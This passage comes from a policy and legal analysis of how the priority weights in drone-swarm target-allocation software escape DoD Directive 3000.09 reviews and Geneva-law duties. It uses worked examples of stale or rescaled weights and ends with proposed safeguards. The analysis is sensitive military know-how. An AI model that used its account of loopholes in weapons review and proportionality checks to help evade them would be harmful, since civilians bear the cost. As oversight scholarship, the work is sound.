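| The weapon completes engagements within limits of time, area and so on that fit commanders' and operators' intentions, or else stops or asks | Covers a strike that is too late or in the wrong place, but not which of two permitted strikes comes first |
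| Relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources | Could cover every setting, depending on who counts as relevant |
| Testers use realistic conditions and analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour | Could show what a set of weights does, if testers try that set |
| Senior officials review the weapon before development and again before fielding | Covers the logic for selecting targets, but many weapons are exempt |

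The phrase about human judgement is the best-known part of the directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not resolving the ambiguities of the 2012 text. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgement could differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. On that view, a commander might need to approve the target weights in one system but never see them in another.

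Among the settings, the directive most plausibly covers target weights, because they can determine whom the group attacks. Before development, the senior reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and intended use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets. DMR's objective has no term for such risks, so a careful reviewer should ask where the system deals with them. But this requirement gives the reviewer no reason to ask why the weights leave a base undefended.

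Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover a loss cost. The directive aims to minimise failures, which its glossary explains as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Sending a drone to near-certain destruction is not an unintended engagement, nor is letting a missile through to save an interceptor.

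Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk for autonomy in weapons. These are standards for a technology, whereas a commander might change the 5% limit in a chance-constrained plan from one mission to the next. The rule on time limits can end an engagement that takes too long, but changing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 can send a drone to a different target without breaking any limit.

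It is also unclear whether a new set of weights requires new tests. The Pentagon's test director can order tests for each new "operating state", which the glossary defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. A list of weights is a vector, so read literally, the definition could allow new tests whenever a commander changed a priority. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted that, since it would discourage commanders from adjusting anything. The more natural reading is that new weights do not create a new operating state, but then a group that passed its tests with a target weight of 1 can fly with a weight of 20 without further tests.

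A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. Changing a weight does not change the algorithm in the usual sense of the word, but it may alter the drone group's behaviour more than rewriting the code would.

### Prioritising without selecting

Many weapons that allocate targets would never reach the senior reviewers, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The glossary lists "prioritizing selected targets" among the things such a weapon may do by itself. If an operator selects ten targets for six munitions, the software can therefore decide which four to leave alone, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

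For this exemption, a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank. If Golden Horde's preloaded playbook had let the bombs attack any GPS jammer they came across, the bombs would probably have counted as autonomous weapons under the 2023 text, although the tests took place under the 2012 version.

Weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt if an operator supervises them and can intervene. The interceptor cost that lets the 4-point missile through could therefore be set without senior review, though a legal review and realistic tests would still be required.

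For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often reviews take place. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required one, and officials later declined to discuss particular weapons with DefenseScoop (2023). Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

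### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text.

Commentators disagree about how much the definitions should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, comes closest to task allocation. They argue that people still take "autonomous weapon" to mean the drone or munition, although the software commanding it may assign the targets and decide when to strike. They would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions.

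The proposed definition would clearly bring an orchestrator that ran the whole process by itself under the directive. It would have less effect on weights, because it still depends on selecting and engaging targets. An orchestrator that only divided approved targets among drones could remain exempt from senior review unless the new text also removed prioritising from the list of things a semi-autonomous weapon may do.

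In a letter about the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. He also doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. Including semi-autonomous weapons was sensible because much allocation software would fall into that category.

A Senate committee has approved language for the 2027 defence bill that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement involves, but would require incident reports and give Congress details of tests. A strike on the wrong people would presumably lead to an incident report, but a task that no drone carried out might not,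 because there may be no incident to report.

### Weights under the law of attack

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether a person or a program matched the weapon to the target. The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

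The rule of **distinction** requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Distinction should be a constraint in the software, like a no-strike list.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A target weight does not measure that advantage, though it may appear to, because it only sets how much one target counts relative to another.

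Suppose an engineer counts each expected civilian death as 5 points and forbids any strike whose harm exceeds the target's weight. A strike on a target with a weight of 4 and one expected death is then forbidden. If someone doubles all the weights, the target's weight becomes 8 and the software permits the strike, although the target is worth no more than before. A multiplier for the main effort could have the same effect.

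Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are lawful, and choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

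Article 57 also says that if several targets would give a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose destroying either of two radar stations would open the same air route, so both have a weight of 10. The available weapon has a 90% chance of destroying the station beside a market and an 85% chance of destroying the one in open country. DMR scores them 9 and 8.5 and picks the station beside the market, while Article 57 favours the other.

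An engineer could build in this rule by treating scores within 10% of each other as equal and choosing the target with the lower expected harm. The 10% would be a judgement about what counts as a similar advantage, and a military lawyer would be better placed to make it than a programmer. The United States has said it doesn't regard this rule as customary law, so American commanders may not be bound by it.

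These rules restrict attacks and rarely concern the tasks that a force leaves undone. One exception is in the First Geneva Convention, to which every state belongs. It requires the parties to take all possible measures without delay after an engagement to search for the wounded. If the bidding keeps assigning drones to target tracking instead because the search has a low weight, that weight may help put the force in breach of the convention.

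### Whether an engineer plans or decides

States have disagreed about who counts as planning or deciding upon an attack. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that these duties bound only commanding officers at battalion or group level and above. It withdrew the declaration in 2005.

An engineer who chose a default weight two years before the war probably neither planned nor decided on an attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and the engineer knew of no particular act. A contractor who adjusts the weights at an airbase for that night's strike may well be planning an attack, and so may a staff officer who reads the default and accepts it. Whether someone counts as planning or deciding on an attack depends on what they know about the operation and how much influence they have over it, regardless of who employs them.

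If the engineer has no duty under Article 57, the staff and the commander still have one, but it requires only feasible precautions. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances. Reading twenty weights before launch is practicable if a screen displays them. If the manufacturer has hidden them, an officer could argue that checking them wasn't feasible, so a worse interface would reduce the officer's duty.

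The precautions required by the law of armed conflict include the choice of means, so a commander who can choose between a planner with visible settings and one without might have to use the first, at least for attacks near civilians. But most commanders use the software their service has bought, so a procurement office has already made the important choice.

At that earlier stage, Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that is developing or buying a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including for modifications. The reviewers can examine the default weights that come with the software, but neither text clearly requires another review when a unit enters new ones.

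### What a commander has to know

Under command responsibility, commanders can be answerable for their subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of the protocol holds superiors responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they failed to do what they feasibly could to prevent or punish it. The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who should have known.

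Command responsibility doesn't fit a default weight well, because software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The doctrine would apply if a staff officer deliberately raised a weight to send strikes into a crowded market and the commander ignored the warning signs. It is more likely that everyone accepts the default value without having thought about it.

The commander's own conduct then matters more, but criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge. Under the court's statute, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launches it knowing that the harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who never opened the settings page will rarely have known that. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, but this gives individual commanders little reason to check the settings.

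In the Čelebići case of 2001, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that superiors need not seek out information about crimes, but are responsible if available information put them on notice. The ruling concerned human subordinates, but a commander who had received a report that an old weight in the allocation algorithm had nearly caused an unlawful strike would still find it harder to plead ignorance after the next mission.

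### Human control of a group

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists some of the phrases governments use for the human role. Britain's policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", while a related British document uses "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks. An operator who approves every target but never sees the algorithm's weights could satisfy most of these phrases, depending on who interprets them.

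*Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, dealt more directly with groups. It discussed how people might direct a swarm as a whole, for example by giving it a goal, and how the robots might coordinate through a central controller, a hierarchy or consensus. Directing the whole swarm is more realistic than expecting a person to steer each robot, but it makes the settings more important, as the orchestrator's more general orders do.

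The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed a set of non-binding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, considered across a weapon's entire life cycle. That wording is broad enough to cover the decisions engineers make. A draft that the expert group discussed in 2025 combined human judgement and control with limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits would be useful, but a drone group could stay within all of them and still give up the wrong task.

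The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future instrument. The 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and says the conference left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The conference therefore created no new duty to set, check or disclose the numbers in a score function.

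### A weight left over from Monday

Because the rules mostly cover the engagement itself, people can still disagree about whether an allocation algorithm takes over any part of command. A hypothetical case helps test the arguments.

On Monday, two unarmed drones help protect a convoy. Watching the road is normally worth 4 points, but the commander approves a weight of 3, which raises its value to 12. On Thursday, the same drones help evacuate a town. The convoy has gone, but nobody has reset the weight. There are now three places to watch, including the road, and the penalty for losing a drone is 10 points. The enemy has a 50% chance of shooting down a drone over the road and can't reach the other two places.

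| Task on Thursday | Net value with the road's weight at 1 | Net value with Monday's weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | 4 − 5 = −1 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Watch the clinic | 6 | 6 |
| Watch the river crossing | 5 | 5 |

With the weight at 1, the drones would go to the clinic and the crossing, but with Monday's weight they go to the road and the clinic, and no drone watches the families crossing the river. The commander sees a map with one drone over the road and one over the clinic, thinks the allocation looks reasonable and approves it.

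Staffs have always turned a commander's intent into ranked lists, so one could argue that the software has taken over nothing. A tired staff could also reuse Monday's list on Thursday without any software. But a high-payoff target list belongs to a particular plan and an officer has approved it, so a reader may notice that it is three days old. A scout posted to the road would also report that there was no convoy, whereas the drone will watch an empty road until the weight changes or the enemy shoots it down.

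They can also say that the commander approved the plan and so remained in command. The commander did approve a drone over the road, but the map showed neither the unwatched crossing nor the 50% chance of losing a drone, so it is hard to argue that the commander accepted either. This objection would fail if the screen had shown both and the commander had still approved the plan, so a better screen could resolve it.

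Their best argument is that people can audit numbers in a way they can't audit judgement. An investigator who finds the weight of 3 can change it to 1, rerun the planner and establish within a minute that the old weight sent the drone to the wrong place. Human staffs have no check as good, because nobody can rerun a lieutenant's decision with one belief changed. The check works only if the software kept its inputs, and it comes too late to help anyone at the crossing.

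Critics can argue, however, that weights interact in ways nobody foresees. On Thursday, an officer might have reviewed the loss cost and thought 10 points was enough to keep drones out of serious danger. That is true at a road weight of 1, but at a weight of 3 the loss cost would have to exceed 14 to send that drone to the crossing instead. So the officer could have checked the loss cost carefully and still been wrong about its effect because of the road weight.

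At least some of the settings' effects are foreseeable, since the planner can try different values and report where the plan changes. This is easy with two settings, but twenty settings with only two possible values each have more than a million combinations, so testers can't show a commander all of them. They can, however, vary one setting at a time around the chosen plan.

The critics' strongest argument is that defaults outlive the missions they were set for. The weight set on Monday was an ordinary command decision that day, but by Thursday it had become an embedded one, even though nobody had changed it. Human organisations also have standing orders that outlast their purpose, but the person who has to carry out such an order may question it.

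The example gives supporters of such software a good argument that numbers can help a commander, but it equally supports the critics' point that they may not help unless someone makes sure they do. It wouldn't raise an issue under Directive 3000.09, because the drones are unarmed.

### Proposed safeguards

Nobody seems to have published a complete scheme for controlling the settings, but several people have proposed parts of one.

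A signed weight set could be a file that lists every setting, the officer who approved it, the operation it was for and the time it expires. The drones would not launch without a current signature, which would have caught Monday's weight. Strachan's call for explicit, limited delegation is consistent with this approach, though he didn't propose signed files. Expiry in flight is harder to handle. Returning every weight to 1 would introduce another default, so the commander would need to approve a fallback along with the weights.

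In the MIT experiment, operators could themselves lift the zero weight on strikes, and three of them carried out strikes against orders. A proper lock would keep the weight at zero until someone authorised to permit strikes released it. The software would also need a constraint against unauthorised strikes, because a task with a weight of zero can still be chosen in a tie.

Clare recommended that the planner show why it could not assign a task. In Thursday's case, it could show that no drone was watching the crossing and that one would go there if the road's weight fell below 2.5. The commander would then see the trade-off as well as the plan, and could correct it without knowing how the algorithm works. Norkin's method of comparing results for different weapon budgets shows a similar trade-off for interceptors.

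The Department of Defense already calls for auditable technology, and the orchestrator contest reportedly requires logs. CSIS wants the armed forces to analyse missions systematically afterwards, using tools that trace how a model reached a decision and let the mission's owner define a good result beforehand. A useful log here would also have to include the settings nobody changed, because a weight set on Monday would not appear in a list of Thursday's changes.

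An air defence crew with twenty seconds can't use most of these safeguards during an attack, so it would have to review the settings before its shift. Signing could also become routine. An officer who has to approve 200 numbers at midnight will probably approve them all without much judgement. The software could reduce this risk by showing only the settings that have changed the plan in recent missions or could plausibly change this one, and by listing beside each setting the tasks that would gain or lose a drone.
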